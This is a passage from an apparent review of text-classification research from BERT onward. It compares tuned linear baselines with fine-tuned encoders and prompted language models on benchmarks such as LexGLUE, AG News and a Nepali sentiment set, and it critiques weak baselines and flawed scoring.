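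Scale probably explains much of the SVM's improvement. The scientific texts average about 30,000 characters and the popular ones about 5,000, so raw counts vary widely between documents. Unit-length TF-IDF removes that variation. Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect on 20 Newsgroups, where switching from counts to unit-length presence features raised an SVM at its default C from 80.4% to 84.7%. With raw counts, the program repeatedly reached its iteration limit before finding the best weights. The last three classifiers in the table use decision trees, which split on whether a feature is above some value, so multiplying a word's feature by a constant does not affect them. Two of them did better on counts, perhaps because counts preserve document length, which is a clue to the class.

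The four-point gap between the SVM and logistic regression on TF-IDF is also suspicious. Wang and Manning found that the two methods gave similar results, and C = 1 regularises logistic regression more strongly than the SVM. Tuning C might close much of the gap, but Seidlmayer and colleagues did not try it.

The SVM's 0.970 is a strong result for an untuned baseline, although the paper's discussion section wrongly gives it as over 98%. Its gap to BioBERT is 1.6 points, or about eight documents in a test set of 500, and the two used different splits of the data. Each class also comes from different publishers, so a classifier can succeed partly by recognising house styles. The SVM's strongest clues included "says" for popular articles and "homeopathic" for alternative medicine. This makes the task unusually favourable to word counts, and Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend further testing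 on texts from other sources.

### A small search that counts as a serious attempt

These results support searching 24 settings for either logistic regression or a linear SVM, slightly fewer than the 30 trials that Yogatama and Smith ran for each task.

| Choice | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word features | single words; single words and pairs | Pairs consistently helped on sentiment but not on topics |
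| Weighting | presence; TF-IDF with sublinear counts | Each was best on some tasks |
| C | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | The best value depends on feature scale and the number of documents |

The researcher should scale every document to unit length, keep the stop words and use the squared penalty. The vocabulary needs a limit only if memory runs short, though dropping terms that occur in only one document saves space with little effect on accuracy. A second run with character n-grams is justified if the text contains misspellings or the language is heavily inflected. NBSVM with β = 0.25 is worth adding for two-class tasks. Naive Bayes with a tuned smoothing constant takes almost no extra compute.

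The researcher should choose the setting by cross-validation on the training set, using the same measure the paper will report. Five-fold cross-validation of one setting on 20 Newsgroups took Fan and colleagues 5.2 seconds, so 24 settings would take about two minutes at that speed, and somewhat longer with word pairs and large values of C. If the best C is 0.01 or 1,000, the researcher should extend the range unless the scores have already levelled off.

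## 2018 to 2023: pretrained encoders and the neglected linear baseline

After Google released BERT in late 2018, fine-tuning a pretrained encoder became the usual way to build a text classifier, and many papers no longer included linear models. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) reviewed this literature in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* and have since extended the review to methods published by May 2026. They found that recent papers largely ignored SVMs and logistic regression, although both still scored well.

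Researchers who did run a linear model often paid it little attention. In 2022, Chalkidis and colleagues published LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal texts, with scores for a linear SVM and seven encoders. They gave training times and model sizes for the encoders but not for the SVM, even though the SVM had the highest micro-F1 on US Supreme Court opinions.

### Six legal tasks

Lin and colleagues took up that result in 2023 and reran the SVM and BERT on the six LexGLUE classification tasks. They kept the linear side simple, using TF-IDF weights for single words, no vocabulary limit and C = 1. They trained the SVM in three ways:

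- One-vs-rest trains a separate yes-or-no SVM for each label. If a document can have only one label, the program picks the one with the highest score. Otherwise it assigns every label with a positive score.
- Thresholding adds a constant to each label's score. Cross-validation on the training data picks the constants that give the best macro-F1.
- Cost-sensitive training counts errors on a label's true members more heavily, and cross-validation picks the extra weight.

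The table gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1. Cost-sensitive results, which it omits, were mostly close to the thresholding ones.

| Task | Words per document | SVM, one-vs-rest | SVM, thresholding | BERT, Lin and colleagues' run | BERT, as published in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A), human rights cases | 1,662 | 64.0 / 53.1 | 68.6 / 64.9 | 61.9 / 55.6 | 71.2 / 63.6 |
| ECtHR (B), the same cases with other labels | 1,662 | 72.8 / 63.9 | 76.1 / 68.7 | 69.8 / 60.5 | 79.7 / 73.4 |
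| SCOTUS, Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 78.1 / 68.9 | 78.9 / 71.5 | 67.1 / 55.9 | 68.3 / 58.3 |
| EUR-LEX, European Union laws | 1,204 | 72.0 / 55.4 | 74.7 / 62.7 | 70.8 / 55.3 | 71.4 / 57.2 |
| LEDGAR, contract provisions | 113 | 86.4 / 80.0 | 86.2 / 79.9 | 87.0 / 80.7 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| UNFAIR-ToS, terms of service | 33 | 94.9 / 75.1 | 95.1 / 79.9 | 95.4 / 80.3 | 95.6 / 81.3 |

On SCOTUS, every version of the SVM beat the published BERT result by about ten points of micro-F1. On ECtHR (A), thresholding raised the SVM's macro-F1 from 53.1 to 64.9, slightly above the published BERT score, but BERT's micro-F1 was still higher.

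That macro-F1 comparison favours the SVM, because only its thresholds were tuned. Lin and colleagues explain that their two extensions rely on training each label separately, so they do not transfer easily to a network that learns all the labels together. This is a good reason to leave out cost-sensitive training, but a researcher can shift thresholds after training for any model that outputs scores, as Górski and colleagues did with their Polish encoder.

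The UNFAIR-ToS scores look high mainly because 89% of the texts have no label, and LexGLUE treats "no label" as a class when scoring. A classifier that never flagged anything would get a micro-F1 of roughly 89.

The SVM could also have been a little stronger. Chalkidis and colleagues had used word pairs and triples and tuned C. On LEDGAR, their SVM reached a macro-F1 of 82.4, above both BERT runs in the table.

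### Truncated documents

The truncated BERT run on ECtHR (A), described in the first section, was one of several that did badly. BERT's micro-F1 was below the plain SVM's on four of the six tasks, even though Lin and colleagues had searched over 12 combinations of input length, learning rate and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training).

BERT lost on the four tasks with long documents. Its 512-token limit covers less than 8% of an average Supreme Court opinion, while a bag of words covers the whole text. On LEDGAR and UNFAIR-ToS, where most documents fit within the limit, BERT was slightly ahead.

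Chalkidis and colleagues had avoided most of this loss on the court cases. They cut each document into up to 64 segments of at most 128 tokens, ran BERT on each segment, and used a second, smaller transformer to combine the results before the final classification layer. When Lin and colleagues did the same, BERT's micro-F1 rose from 61.9 to 70.2 on ECtHR (A) and from 69.8 to 78.8 on ECtHR (B).

Splitting helped less on SCOTUS, where BERT rose from 67.1 to 70.8 but still trailed the SVM by about eight points. In the 2022 results, Longformer and BigBird, which were designed for long documents, scored about 73. Two encoders pretrained on legal text scored 76.4 and 76.6, so unfamiliar vocabulary may have hurt BERT more than document length did on this task.

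Splitting long texts does not always help either. On 20 Newsgroups, where 26% of the messages exceed 512 tokens, Lin and colleagues got a micro-F1 of 85.6 from a tuned BERT that truncated the long messages and 84.9 from one that split them. The linear SVM scored 85.3. The start of a newsgroup message may be enough to identify its topic.

The two methods differed far more in the computing resources they used. The SVM ran on a CPU, while BERT ran on Nvidia V100 GPUs, using four for the search.

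| Training time | SVM, one-vs-rest | SVM, thresholding | BERT, one run at default settings | BERT, with the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 28 s | 59 s | 1 h | 5 h 8 min |
| ECtHR (B) | 29 s | 1 min | 1 h 2 min | 5 h 51 min |
| SCOTUS | 1 min 11 s | 2 min 11 s | 40 min | 3 h 21 min |
| EUR-LEX | 4 min 2 s | 28 min | 6 h 38 min | 38 h 14 min |
| LEDGAR | 28 s | 3 min 26 s | 8 h 44 min | 43 h 48 min |
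| UNFAIR-ToS | 2 s | 3 s | 48 min | 4 h 5 min |

Lin and colleagues describe all the linear methods as hundreds of times faster than BERT, which is true of most of these pairs if BERT's time includes the search. The one-vs-rest SVM was between 34 and about 1,400 times faster than a single BERT run. Thresholding on EUR-LEX, which has 100 labels to tune, had the smallest advantage, at about 14 times.

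### BERT as the weak baseline

By this time BERT had itself become the baseline for new methods, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Scherp and colleagues noticed that papers reported very different scores for the same BERT model on the same data and train-test split. The table shows the lowest and highest BERT scores they collected, counting their own runs, next to the scores of a linear SVM they trained with C = 1. R8 and R52 are Reuters subsets with 8 and 52 topics, Ohsumed contains medical abstracts, and MR contains sentences from film reviews.

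| Accuracy (%) | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, lowest score | 83.1 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 60.5 | 76.1 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF of single words | 83.4 | 97.5 | 94.7 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| BERT, highest score | 87.3 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 73.5 | 86.9 |

On all five collections, the SVM's score falls between the lowest and highest reported BERT scores. A reader could therefore conclude that BERT is worse than a linear model or, on film reviews, ten points better, depending on which paper's BERT score they looked at.

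Four of the five lowest scores come from one paper, which does not report its learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the rate was too high. They also note that the paper used unusual text preprocessing, which may have lowered the scores too.

In their own tests, small changes in the learning rate affected accuracy. Lowering it from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised BERT's accuracy on Ohsumed from 71.5% to 73.5%. But another team had used the same 0.00005 and got 65.7%, almost six points less, so reporting only the learning rate is not enough for others to reproduce a baseline. Batch size, the number of passes through the data and the random seed can also change the result.

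The highest BERT scores may be slightly inflated. Scherp and colleagues say they tuned learning rates by hand, but they describe setting aside validation data only for tasks with several labels per document. They did no similar tuning for the SVM.

Linear baselines copied from other papers can be weak too. The review takes its logistic regression scores from an earlier study, and they trail the SVM by four points on R8 and R52 and by six on Ohsumed. Since the two methods usually perform alike when tuned, that logistic regression was probably too strongly regularised. On four of the five collections, it still beat TextGCN, a neural network that works on a graph of words and documents. TextGCN inspired many similar methods, but Scherp and colleagues conclude that such graphs generally add little to what simpler models extract from the text.

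### The file compressor that seemed to beat BERT

*"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these problems. It was the peer-reviewed version of *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which had proposed classifying text with gzip, an ordinary file compression program. The 2023 version attracted thousands of likes on Twitter within days.

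Gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences, so two similar texts compress better together than two unrelated ones. The method compresses each text separately and then compresses the two joined together. If S is the smaller of the two separate compressed sizes, L is the larger, and J is the compressed size of the joined text, then

distance = (J − S) / L

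If two articles compress to 100 and 120 bytes and their joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance between them is (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If the joined text compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier then assigns the label of the closest training documents, so it has no weights to train.

Jiang and colleagues reported that their gzip classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on AG News, against 94.4% for BERT. They also reported that it beat BERT on all five datasets that differed from BERT's pretraining text: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and romanised Chinese, and Filipino tweets about dengue fever.

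The accuracy calculation was flawed because it effectively gave the method two guesses. The program used the two nearest neighbours, and when their labels differed, as they often did, it counted the answer as correct if either label was right. *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blog summary of the paper, recounts Ken Schutte's objection that a second neighbour should add nothing. If the labels agree, the answer is the same as with one neighbour, and if they differ, the usual practice is to use the closer neighbour's label.

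The paper discloses this only in an appendix, where Jiang and colleagues say they set k = 2 and report "the maximum possible accuracy", whereas the short program in the main text picks a single label. They scored their other nearest-neighbour methods in the same lenient way, but scored BERT and logistic regression on one prediction per document.

Schutte recomputed the results in *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. On AG News, accuracy was 93.7% with two guesses, 87.6% with one neighbour and 86.3% with ties broken at random. These figures imply that only one of the two nearest neighbours had the right label on about 15% of the test documents. On a set of Yahoo questions, accuracy fell from 62.2% with two guesses to 48.5% with one neighbour.

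Schutte also found copies of test documents in the training data. In the Filipino collection, the code had loaded the same 4,015 texts for training and testing, so gzip's near-perfect score there doesn't show how well it classifies new texts. In the Kirundi collection, 90% of the distinct test texts also appeared in the training set, as did 24% in the Kinyarwanda collection. Such copies can help any classifier, especially one that searches for the most similar training document.

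Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, asked whether compression was needed. One alternative keeps the nearest-neighbour method but measures distance as 1 minus the proportion of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. It ignores case, basic punctuation and words of three letters or fewer. The other is a linear SVM on TF-IDF features with scikit-learn's default settings. The last column of the table averages seven collections, including R8 and R52 but excluding the faulty Filipino one. Opitz took the BERT scores from the gzip paper.

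| Accuracy (%) | Kinyarwanda | Kirundi | Swahili | 20 Newsgroups | Ohsumed | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gzip, two guesses | 89.1 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 68.5 | 48.4 | 82.0 |
| Gzip, one neighbour | 83.5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 36.2 | 75.4 |
| Word overlap, one neighbour | 84.5 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61.9 | 38.5 | 76.5 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF | 88.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 87.8 |
| BERT | 83.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 74.1 | 88.1 |

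When scored on one guess per text, gzip no longer beats BERT on any of the three African languages, and on the Chinese news Schutte's figure for gzip is 95.1%, against 95.2% for BERT. Word overlap does slightly better than gzip on average and is much faster. On Opitz's laptop, with 100 labelled examples per class, gzip took almost 16 hours to classify the test set of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, while word overlap took about five minutes.

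The linear SVM beat BERT on all three African languages, though only barely on Swahili, where a multilingual BERT scored higher than the SVM, at 90.6%. A familiar, simple method could therefore match or beat BERT on languages BERT had not been trained on. Jiang and colleagues included TF-IDF with logistic regression in their table of English collections, and it beat gzip on four of the seven even though gzip was allowed two guesses. They left it out of their table for the five unfamiliar collections.

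The paper's neural baselines were also uneven. Between the 2022 and 2023 versions, the accuracy of one recurrent network on Ohsumed rose from 27.1% to 48.1% while gzip's stayed at 52.1%, cutting gzip's lead from 25 points to four. FastText scored 21.8% on Ohsumed in both versions, although an appendix to the 2023 version cites an earlier paper that got 55.7% from fastText with pretrained word vectors. Jiang and colleagues say they could not always replicate published scores, and they left out pretrained vectors on purpose. They also tuned the neural networks on the test set, which gives those networks an advantage, so not all the errors in this comparison favoured gzip.

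Compression methods have continued to appear. Scherp and colleagues list scores for one from *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024). It scores lower than their default linear SVM on all four collections with results. The gap is 1 point on R8 and 24 points on Ohsumed.

### Accuracy as a function of the search

A method for showing how much tuning lay behind a score already existed. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the accuracy to expect from the best of n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number they tried. They estimate it from validation scores that the search has already produced:

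expected best of n = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. Suppose five trials scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. The expected score is 74.4 for one trial and 76.3 for the better of two.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a convolutional neural network on film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, trying 50 hyperparameter settings for each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy when the search covered up to about ten settings, and the neural network did better in larger searches. Two teams that tried different numbers of settings could therefore have reported opposite conclusions about which model was better.

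Dodge and colleagues also found that the best choice of pretrained word representation depended on the computing budget. With less than two hours of computing, the best choice was GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. With about six hours to a day, it was ELMo, an early pretrained language model, with its weights frozen. With ten days, it was ELMo with fine-tuning. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading 2018 conference and found that none included everything they recommend reporting.

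The formula is biased because it treats the n settings as draws with replacement, so it can count the same poor trial twice. In the example above, it gives 78.5 as the expected best of five, although the best of those five trials scored 80. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average, and proposed averaging over all sets of n different trials instead. That average is 76.8 for two settings and 80 for five. In a simulation based on real Reuters results with 25 trials per model, the original formula ranked two neural networks in the wrong order for searches of 20 or more settings. A researcher who wants such a curve should use the corrected version and run more trials than the largest n on the curve.

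A curve of this kind would not have shown that truncation was lowering BERT's score. On ECtHR (A), Lin and colleagues' search over 12 settings raised BERT's micro-F1 by only 1.4 points over the defaults. Splitting the documents, which the search did not include, added more than eight points. A paper therefore needs to report the options searched, the number of trials, and how text beyond the model's length limit was handled.

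The number of trials is also a poor measure of tuning effort when one model trains much faster than the other. At 28 seconds per fit, five-fold cross-validation of 24 SVM settings on ECtHR (A) would take about an hour on a CPU, whereas BERT's 12 settings took five hours on four GPUs. Reporting both the number of settings and the total computing time for each model lets readers judge whether each was tuned fairly.

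## 2023 to 2026: language models against baselines trained on labels

An encoder and a linear SVM can learn from the same labelled documents, so a researcher can compare them on equal terms. A zero-shot prompt uses no labels from the task, while the baseline may have learned from thousands. But the language model's pretraining data may include the test documents.

"Which is better?" can therefore mean several things:

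- Which is better with no labels? Nobody can train a word-count classifier in this case, so the language model's only rivals are keyword rules and guesswork.
- Which is better with a given number of labels? Every method should then get the same labels, and a language model can use them too, either as examples in the prompt or for fine-tuning.
- Which is better for a given amount of money or time? The answer depends on the price of a label and the number of documents to classify.

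Contamination, where test items or their labels appear in the pretraining data, matters mainly when the language model wins. It can raise the model's score but is unlikely to lower it, so a loss to a word-count baseline is still valid evidence. A win on an old public dataset is harder to interpret. Researchers can guard against contamination by testing on newly labelled texts or on texts written after the model's knowledge cutoff.

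Hamzic, Wurzenberger and colleagues (2025) accounted for the cutoff when comparing methods on English and German news articles in *Cybersecurity Text Classification*. A small neural network trained on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces for a text) had an F1 of 0.99 in the pre-cutoff setting. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, had the same F1 in the post-cutoff setting when given a few examples. These scores don't show that the two methods perform equally well, because they come from different settings.

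### How many labels a prompt is worth

A learning curve plots a classifier's score against the number of labels it was trained on. A zero-shot prompt uses no labels, so its score is a horizontal line on the same graph. The break-even count is the number of labels at which the classifier's curve reaches that line. If a prompt scores 85% and a linear classifier scores 78% with 500 labels, 82% with 1,000 and 85% with 2,000, the break-even count is 2,000.

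*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) credits Scao and Rush (2021) with the idea of using learning curves to measure how many labelled examples a prompt is worth. It also cites evidence that few-shot results are inflated when researchers choose the settings on a large labelled development set. Labels used to choose a prompt or tune the baseline's regularization parameter C therefore count toward the label budget.

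Papers that report a break-even count should also give the number of classes. Ten thousand labels give 2,500 examples per class on AG News, which has four classes, but only 500 per class on a task with 20.

Break-even counts are imprecise where the learning curve is flat. Suppose a classifier gains one point each time its number of training labels doubles, and it appears to match a prompt at 10,000 labels. If the prompt's score could be off by 2.7 points in either direction, the true break-even count could be between about 1,500 and 65,000.

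### Fine-tuned models with the same labels

A benchmark published in April 2025 compared twelve models, from classical methods to small and large language models, on 22 datasets. The large models were fine-tuned, so they learned from labels as the classical methods did. Their macro-F1 scores were about 7 points higher than those of the classical methods on average, and as much as 26 points higher. The two groups scored nearly the same on 20 Newsgroups and on WOS-5736, a collection of scientific abstracts. The large models took about 590 times as long to run.

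Stronger baselines would probably have narrowed the gap. The search over regularization settings for logistic regression stopped at C = 1, which often regularizes too strongly when TF-IDF vectors are scaled to unit length. The SVM reached a macro-F1 of 75.9 on short movie reviews and 89.1 on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. In 2012, NBSVM had reached accuracies of 79.4% and 93.2% on the same collections. Both collections have balanced classes, so accuracy and macro-F1 should be close, although the data splits may differ.

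If better features and tuning added 3.5 to 4 points on every dataset, the language models' average lead would fall from about 7 points to about 3. That estimate is probably too generous to the baselines, because NBSVM was designed for two-class tasks, and on most of them it beat an ordinary SVM by about two points or less. Even a 4-point gain would leave most of a 26-point gap. The benchmark also left some of the language models' settings untuned, so a more thorough search might have raised the scores of both the baselines and the language models.

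### Naive Bayes against models with up to a trillion parameters

Sada and colleagues mostly compared a trained baseline with language models prompted without further training. The first section gave some of their AG News results, and the table adds two other collections and more models. Only the methods in the first three rows used the labels, of which there were about 10,000 or 11,000 per collection.

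| Accuracy (%) | Amazon reviews, positive or negative | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | 88.7 | 88.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, zero-shot | 97.4 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, zero-shot | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B), zero-shot | 98.0 | 88.2 | 72.6 |

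Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 97.8% on Amazon and 87.0% on AG News. The larger models were no better than the 27B model on AG News, and GLM-5.2 was the only one to beat it on 20 Newsgroups, by a small margin. When trained on the same labels, the fine-tuned 8B model beat Naive Bayes by 4 to 9 points on all three collections, similar to the average lead in the 2025 benchmark.

In Sada and colleagues' Amazon test, a language model prompted without any labels beat a Naive Bayes classifier trained on 10,000 labelled reviews by almost ten points. They give this result as an example of their conclusion that language models win only in "zero-data" conditions. The result is more favourable to language models than that description suggests, because the classifier did have training data.

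They suspect contamination, since the Amazon reviews have been public for years. To test this, they ran the same comparison on financial news that people had labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7%, the 27B model 73.0% and the 397B model 63.6%. Adding examples to the 27B model's prompt lowered its score to 70.6%.

They are right that contamination can't explain why the language models lost here, but it doesn't follow that contamination explains why they won on Amazon. The financial texts are also public, on the dataset site Hugging Face, and AG News and 20 Newsgroups are old public collections on which prompts did no better than Naive Bayes. The tasks also differ in how well the label names describe the labels. Almost anyone can tell a positive product review from a negative one, but annotators have to decide where "neutral" ends and "bullish" begins. Naive Bayes had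 the labels in this test too and could learn that boundary from them, while the prompted model had to infer it without them.

The break-even counts also depend on the task. Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labels to roughly match the 27B model on the two topic collections, and did not match it on Amazon at any label count tested. DistilBERT overtook Naive Bayes at about 250 labels on Amazon and AG News but did worse at every label count on 20 Newsgroups.

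The figure of 10,000 may be unreliable, partly because it is at or near the largest training size tested. Sada and colleagues also say that the Naive Bayes curves level off well before that size, so a small error in the language model's score would change the figure substantially. With only 500 test documents, that score has a margin of error of nearly four points either way on 20 Newsgroups.

The AG News tie is also doubtful, because the gap grew to about three points when both models classified the same documents (see the first section). The reported p-value of 0.07 for the AG News comparison would be surprisingly low for a difference of 0.1 points but is plausible for a difference of three points. On the shared documents, Naive Bayes had not reached break-even at 10,000 labels.

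The 10,000-label cap puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Sada and colleagues argue that more labels would not change their conclusion, but the TF-IDF classifier in the fastText paper, which was trained on more labels, scored 92.4% on AG News, higher than any zero-shot model here. That classifier also used longer word sequences, so the extra labels may not explain the whole difference between it and the capped baseline.

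Complement Naive Bayes may not be the best classical baseline either. It beat logistic regression by four points on 20 Newsgroups, but Górski and colleagues found that logistic regression beat it by 15 points of macro-F1 on validation data for the Polish safety task. A comparison that includes only one of the two could understate how well word-count classifiers perform.

### Baselines and prompts that failed

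Some published wins for language models depend on baselines that had learned almost nothing. *Adaptable and Reliable Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with classical methods on four datasets. The second column below shows the accuracy of giving every document the most common label, calculated from the paper's class counts. GRU is a recurrent neural network trained on the same labels as the classical methods.

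| Accuracy (%) | Most common label | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | GRU | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 86.6 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Shopping categories | 38.3 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Economic news sentiment | 59.4 | 26.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 43.0 | 40.4 | 38.8 | 69.1 | 51.0 |

Naive Bayes did worse than constant guessing on all four datasets, and logistic regression never beat guessing by more than a fraction of a point. A working word-count classifier should easily separate books from household goods. All the trained methods started from the same processed text and the GRU did well, so the fault is probably in how the classical methods received their features.

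Wang and colleagues conclude that language models often surpass traditional methods. However, zero-shot GPT-4 beat the GRU on only one of the four datasets. Some prompted models also failed, such as Llama 3 8B, which got 39.4% on spam, far below the score from always guessing the most common label. After fine-tuning it got 98.3%, so judging the model by its prompted result alone would badly underestimate it.

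Classical methods did better in other comparisons from this period. In *When XGBoost Outperforms GPT-4 on Text Classification*, Bohacek and Bravansky found that XGBoost, an older ensemble method, beat GPT-4 and Llama 2 at judging whether news was trustworthy. In *On LLM Embeddings for Vulnerability Management*, Talibzade, Bergadano and Drago (2025) got the best accuracy, 74%, from TF-IDF classifiers on records of software vulnerabilities. They attribute this to the records' rigid wording, in which keywords largely determine the label. They copied their prompts from an earlier benchmark, so the language models might have done better with prompts written for the task.

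### Three examples chosen from the whole training set

*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) gives more detail on how each method was run. Its 15 datasets contain abstracts that an expert had accepted or rejected for reviews of drug research. Proboszcz and Cichosz measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier ranks accepted abstracts above rejected ones. A random ranking would score about 0.19 on average.

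| Method | Mean area |
|---|---|
| Random forest on word counts, tuned | 0.556 |
| SciDeBERTa-v2, an encoder for scientific text, fine-tuned | 0.531 |
| Random forest on word counts, default settings | 0.513 |
| Multinomial Naive Bayes on raw counts, default settings | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, three examples | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three examples | 0.335 |

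The best prompted model almost matched Naive Bayes, but Naive Bayes was run in the weak configuration from the second section, with raw counts and a smoothing constant of 1. Better features and smoothing might have put Naive Bayes clearly ahead.

The prompted models used many more labels than the three examples in each prompt. For each abstract, the program searched the training set for the three most similar labelled abstracts and put them in the prompt. Over the whole test, it used about 80% of the training set. The four open-weight models averaged up to 0.476 with similar examples, but only 0.357 with three examples chosen at random, slightly below their zero-shot average of 0.363. The benefit therefore came from searching a large labelled collection, and Proboszcz and Cichosz leave open how well the method would work with only a few labelled abstracts to search.

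The way the researchers read the models' answers mattered about as much. The zero-shot average was 0.228 when they took a plain "yes" or "no", and 0.362 when they used the probabilities the model gave the two words. Asking the model to rate each abstract from 0 to 5 gave only 0.257. A plain "yes" or "no" allows only two ranks, which puts a language model at a disadvantage on any measure that depends on ranking.

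The prompts also left out information that the baselines could learn. The expert had rejected some articles for having the wrong population or study design, but the prompts covered only quality and topic.

### A small language model with a few dozen labels

A researcher with perhaps 100 labels can combine a language model with logistic regression. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, did this on 17 sentence-classification tasks with two to four classes each:

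1. They put each sentence in a prompt that described the task and asked for a label.
2. They gave the prompt to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model that could run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.
3. They ignored the model's answer and took the 4,096 numbers in its final layer.
4. They trained logistic regression on those numbers and the true labels.

Llama 2's own answers averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 77% for zero-shot GPT-4 in late 2023. Logistic regression on Llama 2's internal numbers reached 69% with 10 labels, 75% with 30, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400. The table gives the break-even counts for some tasks.

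| Task | GPT-4 accuracy | Labels per class needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on atheism | 47% | 1 |
| Clickbait | 72% | 2 |
| Irony in tweets | 73% | 10 |
| Sentiment of financial phrases | 82% | 67 |
| Spam | 92% | 125 |
| Legal questions about work | 95% | 250 |
| Movie reviews | 92% | not reached |
| Central bank statements | 67% | not reached |

The combined method eventually beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks, usually with fewer than 100 labels per class. With 100 labels, its average lead was about three points, but this falls to about one point without the atheism task, on which GPT-4 did unusually poorly. When a classifier needs few labels to match GPT-4, the reason can be a bad prompt as well as a good classifier.

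Buckmann and Hill also point out that a researcher needs labels to check a zero-shot model. At an observed accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval is 18 points wide with 100 labelled documents and still 11 points wide with 250. The labels needed for a reasonably precise check would often be enough to train the alternative, and cross-validation lets the researcher use the same labels for training and testing.

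This argument applies best to tasks like these, where a few dozen labels per class were usually enough. A word-count classifier would normally need more labels because it has no pretrained knowledge of language. Buckmann and Hill compared their method with logistic regression on two models built to produce embeddings. With 100 labels, these classifiers averaged 75% and 73% accuracy, so most of the accuracy did not depend on using a generative model.

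### Current closed models on newly labelled text

Most of these comparisons used open-weight models or older commercial ones, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, tested newer closed models against a tuned TF-IDF baseline. Two people independently labelled sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Because the labels were new, the language models could not have memorised them, although they may have seen some of the tweets.

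Baral and colleagues made a serious attempt at the TF-IDF baseline. They tried logistic regression and a linear SVM on words, word pairs and sequences of two to five characters, and tuned the regularisation and class weights. The trained models learned from 2,235 labelled sentences, and the test set had 479.

| | Three classes, macro-F1 | Three classes, accuracy | Five classes, macro-F1 | Five classes, accuracy |
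|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, best on development data | 0.766 | 79.3% | 0.633 | 72.9% |
| NepBERTa, a Nepali encoder | 0.877 | 89.1% | 0.721 | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, zero-shot | 0.896 | 89.1% | 0.838 | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, zero-shot | 0.891 | 88.7% | 0.786 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 0.882 | 88.7% | 0.705 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, zero-shot | 0.790 | 80.4% | 0.622 | 67.4% |

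All three closed models beat TF-IDF by more than 11 points of macro-F1 on three classes without using any labels. A different value of C is unlikely to close a gap that large. More labels would help the baseline, but NepBERTa scored 0.833 with only 224 labels, so pretraining helped more on this task than ten times as many labels.

Claude and the encoder, NepBERTa, were much closer. On three classes, the difference between them was not statistically significant. On five classes, they had almost the same accuracy, but Claude's macro-F1 was 12 points higher because it was better at the extreme labels. Few training sentences had those labels, and both annotators called only 14 strongly negative. A prompted model doesn't need training examples of a rare class if the class name is clear. But the test set had only 7 strongly negative sentences, so the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

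Two choices may have helped the language models. Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, which made the test easier. They also gave Claude sentences in batches of 40 to 60, but gave the other language models one sentence at a time.

Sentiment often depends on more than vocabulary. One tweet said that girls had died without justice because of the prime minister, and gave him the Children's Day greetings that the writer could not give the girls. The annotators labelled it negative, but NepBERTa labelled it positive in all three training runs, apparently because of the greeting. Word counts are even less informative when the label depends on facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but neither city's name generally indicates whether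 a sentence is true.

### What the label names leave out

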